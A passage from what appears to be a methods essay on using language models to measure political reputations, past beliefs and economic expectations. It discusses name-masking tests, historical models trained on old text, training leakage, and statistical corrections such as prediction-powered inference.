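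Benoit and colleagues ran part of this test. They masked the party names in GPT-4o's summaries and had GPT-4o score the summaries again. The new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ones. They conclude that the names made no meaningful difference.

That conclusion is too strong. Only 49% of the summaries contained a name to mask, so many of the comparisons were between identical texts. A correlation would also not detect a uniform shift, such as the names moving every score one point to the right, which is why the procedure above compares the scores themselves.

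The most serious problem is that GPT-4o wrote the summaries from manifestos that still contained the parties' names. Benoit and colleagues noticed that when a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the manifesto's overall ideology, while Claude and Gemini more often only noted the absence. If GPT-4o could see the party's name, its inference could also reflect the party's reputation, and masking the name in the finished summary wouldn't remove that influence. A stricter test would mask the manifestos before any model summarised them.

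*Mapping Ideological Strategies*, a 2025 conference abstract by Navarrete, proposes a design closer to this. Party identifiers are removed from manifestos, parties' social media posts and individual politicians' posts before a model scores them. Navarrete then compares the scores with the views of experts and voters to see which kind of text best matches how people see each party. She expects parties to look more moderate in their manifestos than on social media. If she is right, a party's score will depend on which of its texts the researcher supplies, even with party identifiers removed.

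### Authors a model can recognise without a name

A model may still recognise who wrote a text after the name is removed. With the authors' names removed, average support in the Spanish study was −0.35 for Abascal's posts, 0.47 for Sánchez's and 0.28 for Feijóo's. The personas may have disliked what Abascal's posts said, but Yeste and colleagues warn that the model may also have partly recognised him as the author. They had left other politicians' names in the posts because many posts would have made little sense without them.

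The masking test can help detect this. If the gap between the unnamed manifestos in the invented example had been 33 points instead of 20, almost as large as the gap with the correct names, the model would probably have been recognising the parties. A researcher can also ask the model to guess who wrote each masked text and exclude the texts it identifies correctly. But a model that recognises an author strongly enough may also ignore a false name, and the test would then understate the effect of reputation.

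The same doubt applies to O'Hagan and Schein's comparison of the two uses of a model. GPT-3.5 scored US senators from their names alone and then scored a sample of 250 tweets from each senator. With the best prompts, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94, though the correlation was lower within each party. O'Hagan and Schein take this as a sign that the model's judgments are consistent, but the scores would also correlate if the model had recognised the senators from their tweets, which were old enough to be in its training text.

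To answer the worry about training text, O'Hagan and Schein invented scenes that no model could have seen. In one, a student tells his parents about a new community garden. His father mutters "these people" and says that he goes to work every day and this is what he sees. GPT-4's scores for the parents in 24 such scenes were very close to the researchers' own impressions. Because the parents were invented, GPT-4 could not have recalled their reputations and must have used the words in the scenes.

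However, O'Hagan and Schein describe the father's behaviour as "commonly stereotyped as conservative". His score still depends on a prevailing belief about how conservatives talk, and masking would not remove that dependence. A researcher can, however, define the scale in the prompt. Benoit and colleagues described all seven points for each issue. For example, a 7 on taxes and services meant minimal public spending and very low taxes. A model can still misapply such a definition, but other people can then read the text and check.

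## Cases where prevailing belief is the thing to be measured

For some research questions, the prevailing belief is the right answer even when it is false. An economist studying a stock-market bubble wants to know what investors expected before the crash, and a model that gave her the later prices would not answer her question. The same is true for research on an agency's reputation, or on what people thought of a law a century ago. If language models return prevailing belief, they should be good instruments for such questions, provided researchers can work out whose belief it is and when it was held.

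### The reputations of US federal agencies

In February 2025, as the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was laying off federal staff, the political scientist Adam Bonica found that it was more likely to lay off staff at agencies with a liberal reputation. His measure of reputation came from a survey of more than 1,500 federal executives conducted over ten years earlier, in 2014.

To avoid hindsight, Wu updated the ratings with three open-weight models from before the layoffs. He asked each model three times, for each of the 7,503 possible pairs of 123 agencies, which agency "is perceived to be more liberal". He turned the answers into scores with the same pairwise method as for senators. On Llama 3.3's scale, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission are among the most liberal agencies, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Joint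 Chiefs of Staff are among the most conservative.

Wu then used the scores to predict which agencies had layoffs by 12 May 2025, allowing for each agency's budget and staff numbers. Higher scores mean a more conservative reputation, so a negative coefficient means agencies with a liberal reputation were more likely to have layoffs.

| Model | Parameters | Correlation with the 2014 survey | Coefficient for ideology (standard error) |
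|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.90 | −5.55 (1.23) |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 billion | 0.80 | −4.57 (1.21) |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 0.82 | −5.24 (1.26) |

Each coefficient is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Budget and staff numbers made no statistically significant difference.

The correlations suggest that the models had learned roughly how officials saw the agencies. They can't show that the models had learned anything newer than 2014. A model that repeated the old reputations would match the old survey even better, and the training text may have included the survey's results, which were published in 2018. Where a model and the survey differ, nobody can tell whether the agency's reputation has changed or the model is wrong.

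The models and the survey also reflect different people's views. Each executive rated the three agencies they worked with most, plus a random selection of others. The models can compare all 123, but Wu accepts that they lack insiders' knowledge and may misjudge agencies that few people write about. A small group ordered the layoffs, and their perceptions mattered most. If that group saw an agency differently from the journalists who write about it, a model trained largely on public text would probably miss the difference.

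### A scale that no survey can check

Wu's second scale concerns how far people see each agency as a "knowledge institution", one that creates, distributes or legitimises knowledge. The idea comes from the far-right writer Curtis Yarvin, who collectively calls universities, the media and the civil service "the Cathedral" and wants to dissolve it. Vice-President JD Vance has referred to Yarvin's ideas in speeches and podcasts. Llama 3.3 ranked the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Education, USAID and NASA highest.

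Agencies that scored higher on this scale were more likely to have layoffs. The coefficient was 5.00 when Wu left ideology out. It fell to 3.21 when he added Llama's ideology scores and to 2.98 when he used the 2014 survey's ratings instead. Both lower coefficients are a little over twice their standard errors, so the evidence for a separate effect is much weaker than the evidence for ideology.

Because no survey can confirm such a scale, Wu proposes two conditions for using a model in place of experts. The first is a substantive theory, meaning a strong reason to think that the trait affects the outcome. The second is a measurement gap, meaning that researchers can't survey people now but could have before the event. If nobody could have surveyed them even then, Wu thinks the training text probably contains too little about the trait.

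Requiring a theory guards against trying prompts until one works. Asking a model for a new scale takes almost no effort. A researcher who tried twenty traits unrelated to the layoffs, and counted any result with a probability below 5% as a finding, would get one false finding on average. But a theory is weak protection if the researcher picks it after seeing the results. Wu chose his second trait when the cuts were already under way, so the models' early release dates didn't rule out hindsight in his choice.

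### Whether an early cutoff keeps out hindsight

Even a model released before the layoffs could have learned which agencies people wanted to cut. Wu acknowledges that people expected job cuts once Donald Trump won the election, and he cites scholarly chapters from 2019 about the Cathedral. The models' training text could therefore include years of attacks on the agencies that DOGE later targeted.

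An attack published in 2019 is part of an agency's reputation in 2024, so a model trained on it can still measure that reputation. But the model's ratings can mislead a study of why the layoffs happened. Suppose campaigners decide to abolish an agency for some other reason and call it liberal to win support. A model trained on their articles will rate the agency as liberal, and the rating will predict the layoffs, even though the plan to abolish the agency came before its reputation.

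For ideology, the 2014 survey largely removes this worry, because it predates Trump's first presidential campaign and still predicts the layoffs. The knowledge scale has no similarly early counterpart, but a researcher could rebuild it using a model whose training text ended years earlier, before discussion of these cuts began. If the new scale still predicted the layoffs, advance discussion of the targets would be a much less likely explanation.

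### Whether the politics of COVID-19 was foreseeable

An early cutoff also lets researchers ask a model about an event that nobody had heard of when its training text was written. By the time pollsters could ask Americans about COVID-19 restrictions, politicians had begun to take sides, so polls can't easily show whether voters would have divided the same way without their influence. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) examines this question using GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019.

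Each prompt opened with a speaker's politics, such as "I am a strong conservative and a lifelong Republican", and their 2016 vote for Trump or Hillary Clinton. It then mentioned the pandemic and a controversy over one of 49 issues, such as whether masks should be mandatory, and stopped where GPT-3 had to complete the speaker's opinion. Varying the wording produced 179 questions for each side. Kozlowski and colleagues collected 500 completions of each, or 179,000 in total, and used software to score whether a completion was closer in meaning to phrases such as "good idea" or "bad idea". They counted a forecast as correct if the simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones did in surveys.

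GPT-3 got the direction of the partisan difference right in 84% of cases. This pattern was less obvious before 2020 than it may seem now. Psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and some liberals had long distrusted vaccines. When GPT-3 gave reasons for the opinions, its simulated liberals tended to appeal to safety and to trust in government and science, while its simulated conservatives tended to appeal to freedom and distrust of those institutions. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that Trump's early stance "channeled a zeitgeist already present among Trump's constituency".

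The prompts stated that the pandemic was a major political issue and that there was a lot of controversy, so the study tests whether GPT-3 could predict which side each group would take in a dispute, not whether it could predict the dispute itself. The earliest real surveys found little division between the parties. The 84% figure also doesn't measure how large the differences were, and many of the issues it counts separately overlap, such as mask mandates and ending mask mandates. GPT-3 still did much better than chance in tests by Kozlowski and colleagues that allowed for related questions.

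Hindsight may also have influenced the questions' wording. The researchers knew which arguments came later, and phrases such as "letting individuals choose" already sounded conservative in 2019. Replacing "mandate" with "requirement" weakened some of the differences over vaccines but didn't reverse them. GPT-3 did worse on two questions that didn't mention rules or choice. It showed no partisan difference on whether masks work, and the conservatives it simulated were more likely than the liberals to call the virus dangerous.

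Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such misses may mark places where history took an unexpected turn. Many of the simulated conservatives who feared the virus described it as a foreign weapon, and politicians could perhaps have framed it that way. But GPT-3 may instead have been wrong about conservatives in 2019, and no survey from that year can show which explanation is right. It got the direction right on 35 of 37 questions about established issues such as abortion and gun control, but its training text was full of arguments about those issues.

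These answers draw mostly on text by people who write about politics online, and the prompts specified strong partisans. The study is therefore better evidence of how committed liberals and conservatives argued in 2019 than of what less engaged voters thought.

### Economic expectations and their errors

Economists have long surveyed people's expectations, because these affect what people buy, build and sell. But the surveys cover few topics, and older ones are scarce. In *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, Bybee (2023) tried to fill these gaps by using a language model to generate expectations from old news. He took 300 random articles from each month of the Wall Street Journal from 1984 to 2021 and gave GPT-3.5 their headlines one at a time. For each headline, he asked whether the news would increase or decrease the S&P 500 share index, then repeated the question for inflation,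 employment and other quantities.

To get one figure for each period, he counted the "increase" answers (I) and the "decrease" answers (D) and left out the uncertain ones:

F = (I − D) / (I + D)

If a month's headlines gave 60 increases, 40 decreases and 200 uncertain answers, F would be 20/100, or 0.2.

The expectations that GPT-3.5 generated for shares agreed with surveys about as well as such surveys agree with one another. Averaged over three months, they had a correlation of 0.59 with a survey of chief financial officers and 0.35 with a monthly survey of individual investors. The average of these correlations, 0.47, is slightly higher than the 0.43 that earlier researchers found among existing surveys of this kind.

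The generated expectations also reproduced the investors' mistakes, which is a success for a study of investors' beliefs. Investors tend to expect high returns after shares have already risen, and their expectations are, if anything, negatively correlated with what shares do next. Bybee found both patterns in the generated expectations. GPT-3.5's training text covered nearly the whole period, so it could have contained the later prices, but the answers did not follow those prices.

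Bybee makes a similar claim about professional forecasters, who tend to change their forecasts too little when news arrives. Economists detect this by comparing each forecast error with the revision before it:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

If forecasters raise their inflation forecast from 2% to 3% and inflation turns out to be 4%, they moved in the right direction but not far enough. A positive b means this happens regularly. Bybee replaced the revision with GPT-3.5's expectation and again got a positive b, 0.14 across all the series he tested, compared with 0.12 for the forecasters' own revisions.

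However, this test measures the forecasters' errors, not the model's. GPT-3.5's score runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't include a predicted inflation rate, so it has no forecast error to measure. The result shows that forecasters had not fully used the information in the headlines, but it doesn't show that the model underreacts as they do. The evidence from share prices better shows that generated expectations can share people's errors.

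To check whether GPT-3.5's answers relied on training text about later events, Bybee repeated the exercise with articles published after that text ended in September 2021. The generated expectations had a correlation of 0.46 with those of individual investors over 79 weeks, and 0.61 with forecasters' revisions. The second figure is less reliable than its 65 observations suggest, because they all come from the same five quarters. In the original sample, the generated expectations were also much more closely related to forecasters' revisions than to what later happened.

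Bybee asks whose beliefs these are and suggests that GPT-3.5, trained on a wide range of text, may be something like a "representative agent", economists' term for one imagined person who stands for everyone. A simpler possibility is that the scores mostly reflect the outlook of the Wall Street Journal, which many investors, executives and forecasters read. The model stayed the same throughout, so any change over time came from the headlines. Comparing the scores with a survey of households that rarely read financial news would help separate these explanations.

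Chaudhry (2025), in *Bybee 2025 Discussion*, proposes a way to separate what the model brings from what the headline adds. In his simple account, an expectation is a weighted average of a prior belief m and a piece of news s:

E = θs + (1 − θ)m

Here θ is the weight on the news. To find m, he suggests giving the model headlines about celebrity gossip and making it choose between "increase" and "decrease". The gossip is irrelevant, so the answers should reveal the model's starting point. To find what the model responds to, he would write headlines in which share prices have risen while companies' cash flow has grown little, and others in which the reverse is true. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) instead compares the activations of a small open model in Bybee's setting when it uses the same news to forecast different quantities.

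More recent work tries to reproduce individuals' answers. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) generated an optimism score from 0 to 100 for each of 6,075 survey answers by chief financial officers between 2002 and 2025. The scores matched the differences between executives "reasonably" well, and more information in the prompt made them more accurate. For executives who had answered before, the prompt included their earlier scores, so a fair test compares the generated scores with a forecast that repeats each executive's last answer. The prompts contained no later scores, but a model asked how optimistic an executive was in the summer of 2008 may still have been trained on thousands of articles about the crash that autumn.

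### Models trained only on old text

Telling a modern model to forget the crash doesn't work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that later knowledge can still affect the answers, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* calls the result "historical blur", in which each detail is plausible but the whole belongs to no particular time. Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on text from before a chosen date.

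GPT-1914, an early example, is a small model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) estimates that training it on rented computers might have cost $1,440. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a larger model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters. According to daily.dev, researchers at the University of Zurich have built a family of models called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the same approach to Classical Chinese. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions.

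It is hard to keep later facts out of a model trained on old text. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The released version still contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can get in through modern introductions or footnotes in old books, and through documents that libraries have misdated. Levine and colleagues also found that the most accurate software for reading scans of old pages sometimes inserts modern facts.

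One way to test a model's cutoff is to measure the probability it assigns to descriptions of dated events. TypewriterLM assigns lower probability to events after 1913 than to earlier ones, while the date makes little difference for a modern Llama model. talkie also assigns lower probability to events after its cutoff. But talkie has information about the United Nations, so a model can pass this test and still have learned about particular later events.

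Turning such a model into a chatbot exposes it to more modern influence. Levine and colleagues took their first question-and-answer examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but then used Claude to judge talkie's replies. After this stage, a smaller version wrote in the numbered lists common on websites. The version without post-training is probably safer for measuring old attitudes.

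*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English writing from 1831 to 1930, using 866 questions drawn from 187 texts. Among models scored on the probabilities they gave to genuine period answers, talkie's base version did best. When models wrote their own answers, the modern ones were well ahead. On passages that had to suit a particular writer or character, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and the chat version of talkie scored 32.9, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. Modern models still tended to caricature the past, using too many "thees" and "thous" and making women too pious.

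The probabilities a model assigns to statements are more useful for studying attitudes than its imitations of people. A historian could take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and compare the probabilities a model gives it for different decades, countries or kinds of writing. This could show when a rule of manners became normal, which a single convincing imitation of a Victorian could not. But Underwood and colleagues say that no model they tested is good enough for this yet.

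### Whose past the text records

The historian Benjamin Breen describes the appeal of these models as "talking to the collective consciousness of an era", in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* This is close to Groys's zeitgeist-machine, but for a past era. Old text cannot fully capture a collective consciousness, because people of the same era disagreed and most left little writing.

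One question in *Chronologic* asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. In 1882 a commission of the colonial government gave him much of the credit, but in 1922 the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote that Indians themselves had led the way. A researcher who asks a model only what people thought at the time may get whichever view was more common in print. Naming the writer's background helps. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong backgrounds, its score for writing suitable passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

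*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that these models represent surviving archives, not past minds or populations. Its "validity ladder" separates claims about texts, discourse and populations. If a model assigns high probability to hostile statements about immigrants in American newspapers of 1910, that is fairly direct evidence about the newspapers in its training text. It is weaker evidence about how Americans argued over immigration, since pamphlets and foreign-language papers may be missing from that text. To conclude that most Americans were hostile, a historian would need evidence about the people who wrote nothing.

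The gap between surviving texts and what people believed is widest for psychologists who hope to run surveys and experiments on simulated people from the past. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes these psychologists' warning that such texts probably don't represent the people of a period, because elites wrote most of them. Developers can narrow the record further by using whichever texts are easiest to obtain. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticises talkie on these grounds and warns that ready-made collections can reproduce the narrow views of certain people.

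For most of the nineteenth century there are no opinion polls to check a model against. George Gallup began regular national polling in the United States in 1935, so researchers could test a model with a 1939 cutoff and enough American text by comparing its answers with polls from the late 1930s. They could also see which groups it represents badly. If the model did well, it would be more reasonable, though still risky, to trust a similar model for 1913.

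### Keeping models as records

Unlike a survey archive, a saved model can answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. In 2035, a political scientist could ask Llama 3.3 about a trait of federal agencies that nobody considered important in 2024.

Using a language model to measure prevailing belief works only if the model remains available and unchanged. Wu points out that Nicholas Napolio's earlier scale of federal agencies relied on an unidentified version of GPT-4 that may no longer be available, so nobody can reproduce it. Researchers can store open-weight models themselves. Kozlowski and colleagues propose training models on text in chronological order and saving a copy after each period. Comparing the copies from before and after a speech or a law might then show how it changed public argument. They acknowledge that much web text has unreliable dates, that older text is often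 of lower quality, and that the model may lose what it learned first.

Even an unchanged model is hard to date, because its answers can reflect a time a year or two before its cutoff. An archive would therefore be more useful if it stored each model with a small survey of a known group of people, taken in the same month, about reputations and expectations. Later researchers could compare the model's answers with the survey to learn which beliefs the model had captured, and whose, before asking it anything new.

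## What goes wrong when belief is used in place of fact, and how to correct for it

Reputation was the right thing to measure in Wu's study of federal layoffs, because the people who ordered the cuts acted on what they thought of each agency. But a researcher who treats the same kind of score as a record of what agencies or senators do can be badly mistaken. Even if the score predicts the outcome she is studying, she can't tell from that whether conduct or reputation is responsible.

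### One coefficient, two explanations

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether senators who vote more conservatively raise more money from small donors. She has no voting data, so she asks a language model to score the senators. Each score, R, has three parts:

R = T + M + e

T is how conservatively the senator votes. M is the part of the senator's reputation that has nothing to do with votes, such as loyalty to a president on television, and e is random noise. The three parts are independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5, so the variance of R is 2.5. If she regresses donations, Y, on the score, the slope is

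Cov(R, Y) / Var(R)

Suppose first that donors care only about votes, so Y = T + u, where u covers everything unrelated to the score. R and Y share only T, so their covariance is Var(T) = 1 and the slope is 1/2.5 = 0.4. Now suppose that donors respond only to the television appearances, so Y = M + u. The covariance is Var(M) = 1, and the slope is again 0.4.

The fit and the standard error are also the same in both cases, so more data would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise. If votes have an effect of a and the rest of the reputation has an effect of b, the slope is (a + b)/2.5, so a slope of 0.4 fits any a and b that add up to 1.

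A researcher who knows that her scores are imperfect might apply the standard correction, dividing the slope by 0.4, the share of the score's variance that comes from votes. This gives an effect of 1 in both cases. That is right if donors care about votes, but if they care only about television, the true effect of votes is zero and the correction makes the error larger.

She could separate the two explanations by measuring the votes, T, directly for some senators and regressing donations on both T and the score, R. If donors care about votes, the coefficients are 1 on T and 0 on R. If donors care about television, the coefficients are −2/3 on T and 2/3 on R, because R − T = M + e, which has a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 1 with donations.

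Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give the general result for economists who use model answers as data. The slope on an imperfect label is the true effect multiplied by one number, plus a second number that depends on whether the label is related to the other causes of the outcome. In the donor example, the slope is 0.4 in both cases, since it is 0.4 × 1 + 0 if votes matter and 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 if television does. Neither number can be worked out from the label's average accuracy alone.

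### How scores go wrong in practice

Models probably measure well-known subjects better than obscure ones, though the evidence is indirect. In *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) had a GPT model rate countries' values from memory, and its ratings correlated well with the World Values Survey, which polls people around the world. They didn't expect memory to work as well for US counties, so they had models search the web and write a report on each county before rating it. Uneven accuracy can create a false finding. For example, if the variance of the noise in ideology ratings is 0.5 for senators but 3 for state legislators, the estimated slope between ideology and donations could be 0.4 for senators but only 0.2 for state legislators. A researcher would then conclude that donors care half as much about ideology in state politics, even if they care equally.

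A model can also make the same errors as the experts used to check it. In the Varieties of Democracy project, several experts rate each country in each year on hundreds of indicators, such as whether journalists censor themselves. Asirvatham and colleagues gave models only a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, and asked for ratings on 21 of these indicators. GPT-5's ratings correlated on average at 0.71 with the experts' consensus, while a single expert's correlated at 0.57 with the consensus of the other experts. This is good evidence that GPT-5 could stand in for one of the experts, but much weaker evidence that the model or the experts are right about 1823, because both probably learned from many of the same histories.

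GPT-5-mini, which scored 0.68, could have learned the countries' reputations even if, as Asirvatham and colleagues argue, it is too small to have memorised the experts' ratings. The even smaller GPT-5-nano scored only 0.38, although it classified texts supplied in the prompt nearly as well as GPT-5. This suggests that the country ratings depend heavily on what a model has stored.

Training text can also contain the outcome that a researcher wants to predict. When Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in Congress, it completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. GPT-4o was 91.2% accurate at predicting whether the House had passed a bill, but predicting failure every time would have scored 92.6%, since only 7.4% of the bills passed. It could also remember a bill's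 description without remembering whether the bill passed. Ludwig and colleagues cite a clearer case from Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa, in which Llama 2 mentioned Covid-19 in over a quarter of cases when asked to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019.

Results can change when a company updates its model, sometimes without notice. Ludwig and colleagues cite Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling, who found that GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt changed from month to month although OpenAI had announced no change. Switching models or prompts can change results even more. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts for each model, then related the labels to share returns over the next ten days. The coefficient for good news ranged from −1.58 at the 5th percentile to 1.19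 at the 95th.

Part of that range may come from the regression, which also included the model's rating of how big the news was and an interaction between the two. That makes the coefficient for good news alone hard to interpret. Results for the bills were steadier. Of fifteen relationships between a bill's topic and facts about its sponsor or chamber, only one clearly changed sign between the 5th and 95th percentiles, though most varied in size by more than a factor of two. With that much variation, a researcher could still try models and prompts until one gave the result she wanted.

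*Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) recommends comparing GPT, Claude and open models as a robustness check, much as researchers compare human coders. But all nine configurations in the 2024 election study overpredicted Kamala Harris's popularity, so their average was also too high.

The donor example shows how little averaging can help. Suppose nine models' scores share the same T and M and differ only in their noise. Any two models' scores will have a correlation of 2/2.5 = 0.8, which looks reassuring. Averaging all nine reduces the noise variance from 0.5 to about 0.06, but raises the slope only from 0.40 to 0.49. With an unlimited number of models, the slope would reach 0.5 both in the case where votes matter and in the television case. In the case where votes matter, that is still half their true effect.

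### Checking a sample by hand

The best remedy is to check some of the model's answers and use the errors to correct the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 floor speeches support stricter gun laws:

1. The model labels all 10,000 speeches and calls 62% of them supportive.
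2. The researcher draws 200 speeches at random, and trained readers label them without seeing the model's labels.
3. On these 200 speeches, the model's figure is 60% and the readers' is 52%, so the model overstates support by 8 points.
4. The researcher subtracts this error from the model's figure for all the speeches: 0.62 − (0.60 − 0.52) = 0.54.

The corrected estimate is 54%, higher than the readers' 52%, because the model classified a slightly smaller share of speeches as supportive in the sample of 200 than in the full set. This suggests that the random draw included a few too many unsupportive speeches, and the correction adjusts for that.

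The 95% confidence interval around the corrected figure is

± 1.96 × √(v/200 + w/10,000)

where v is the variance of the model's errors on the checked speeches and w is the variance of its labels. Suppose that the model wrongly called 20 of the 200 speeches supportive and missed 4 that were. Then v is about 0.114 and w is about 0.236.

| Method | Estimated support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 10,000 speeches | 62% | 61% to 63% |
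| Readers alone, 200 speeches | 52% | 45% to 59% |
| Model corrected by readers | 54% | 49% to 59% |

The model alone gives the narrowest interval, but it estimates the wrong quantity. The corrected estimate is about as precise as if the readers had labelled 420 speeches, so the model saves them more than half the labelling.

A bad model can make matters worse. In this example, if the model and the readers disagreed on more than about a quarter of the speeches, the corrected interval would be wider than the readers' own. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ, that depends on their quality:

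0.52 + λ × (0.62 − 0.60)

A weight of 1 gives 54%, while a weight of 0 ignores the model and gives the readers' 52%. Researchers can also work out in advance how many speeches to check. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for this, and warns that treating a model's predictions as checked labels leads researchers to plan samples that are too small.

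None of this helps if the readers share the model's mistake. If they see Lindsey Graham's name on a speech and judge it by his reputation, the correction will move the estimate towards that reputation. Hiding the names, as in the name-masking test, reduces this risk. Readers also make ordinary mistakes, which *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses. The sample must also be random, because checking only speeches by well-known senators doesn't show how the model errs on other senators.

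### Correcting a comparison between groups

Researchers usually want to explain labels as well as count them, for example by asking whether Democrats' speeches support gun laws more often than Republicans' do. High accuracy does little to prevent false differences in such comparisons. Suppose exactly half of each party's speeches are supportive and a model is 90% accurate for both parties. If its errors all follow the parties' reputations, it will label 60% of the Democrats' speeches and 40% of the Republicans' as supportive, a 20-point gap when the true gap is zero.

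In a simulation by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their solution, design-based supervised learning, gives every speech a corrected value:

ỹ = g + (c/π) × (y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the readers' label, based on the model's label and anything else known about the speech. The readers' actual label, y, is 1 for supportive and 0 for unsupportive. The indicator c is 1 if readers checked the speech and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the researcher would choose that speech for checking.

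With 200 checks among 10,000 speeches, π is 0.02, so each error that the readers find counts fifty times to account for the speeches nobody checked. An unchecked speech with a prediction of 0.9 keeps the value 0.9. If readers check a speech with the same prediction and find it unsupportive, its value becomes 0.9 + 50 × (0 − 0.9) = −44.1. That value makes no sense for a single speech, but the values are right on average, and the researcher uses them in her regression in place of the model's labels. The method never uses a speech's own checked label to train the prediction for that speech, because that would make the predictions look better than they are.

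The probability of checking can differ between speeches, provided the researcher knows it and it is never zero. She could check 10% of the speeches by obscure members and 1% of those by famous ones, which would put the readers' effort where the model is probably weakest. Egami and colleagues show that the correction works however biased the model's labels are, and that better labels make the result more precise.

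Their method covers labels used as the outcome of a regression. In the donor example the score is the predictor, so the researcher would need a different correction, using senators whose votes, scores and donations she knows. There are also only 100 senators. Checking 20 would give a very imprecise correction, and a researcher who can find the voting records of 20 can usually find the rest.

### When uncorrected answers are safe

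Ludwig and colleagues set different conditions for two uses of a model. If a researcher wants to predict an outcome from text, such as whether a bill will pass, there must be no training leakage, meaning that overlap between the model's training text and her documents must not make the predictions look better than they would be on the documents she cares about. Using an open model released before the documents were written meets this condition, and using confidential files usually does too. Drawing documents at random from a fixed collection also meets it, but the result describes performance only on that collection, parts of which the model may have memorised.

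If the researcher wants to measure something in the text and relate it to other facts, she also needs a sample of texts whose labels have been checked. Ludwig and colleagues prove that uncorrected labels are safe for every possible question only if they match the researcher's own standard on every text. A small average error doesn't make them safe, because the errors may correlate with whatever she is studying.

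They tested the correction on bills that trained annotators had already labelled by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, treated only 250 of the annotators' labels as known, and estimated how a bill's topic was related to facts such as its sponsor's party. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the right answer, for a typical combination of prompt and question and for one at the 5th percentile.

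| Model | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, 5th percentile | Corrected, median | Corrected, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

For GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the uncorrected intervals were nearly as good as the corrected ones in the typical case. But a researcher without checked labels can't tell whether her case is typical or one of the worst. Results were similar with only 125 checked bills, and the corrected estimates were always more accurate on average than estimates from the checked bills alone. The correction also removes much of the temptation to try prompts until one gives the desired result, since every prompt, once corrected, estimates the same quantity.

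Asirvatham and colleagues are much more optimistic about uncorrected answers. They compared models' labels with people's on more than 1,000 yes-or-no classification tasks from about 300 datasets. The best models had a median accuracy of 85%, and no model did significantly worse on datasets published after its training text ended. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that checking a small sample by hand is useful but "not necessary in many cases". OpenAI supported the research, and two of the three authors worked there.

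Their accuracy figures don't justify skipping the check when the labels will go into a regression. Egami and colleagues found substantial bias in a range of accuracy that includes 85%. At the tenth percentile of tasks, even the leading models were right only about half the time or slightly more, and a researcher has to check some labels to know whether her task is one of these.

Their evidence that models measure what is in the text is stronger. They had GPT write 1,000 campaign speeches for British Labour politicians that did not mention the environment. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT rated the speeches' support for the environment at 2 on average, and at 94 after paragraphs on the subject were added. GPT therefore did not assume that a left-wing speaker must support the environment. In another test, they invented extracts from earnings calls, dated late 2013, for 160 real companies and made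 each extract optimistic or pessimistic at random. GPT's ratings of the companies' prospects followed the invented optimism and had no visible relation to how the shares performed in 2014.

These tests cover speeches that don't mention a subject and extracts whose tone is fairly plain. Reputation can influence a model more when the text is vague. For example, party labels changed how models read Austrian manifesto statements on immigration. Still, if a researcher supplies clear texts and wants only a rough description of them, the model's uncorrected labels are often good enough. Uncorrected scores are much harder to defend when the model rates politicians or agencies from their names alone.

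### When no checked standard exists

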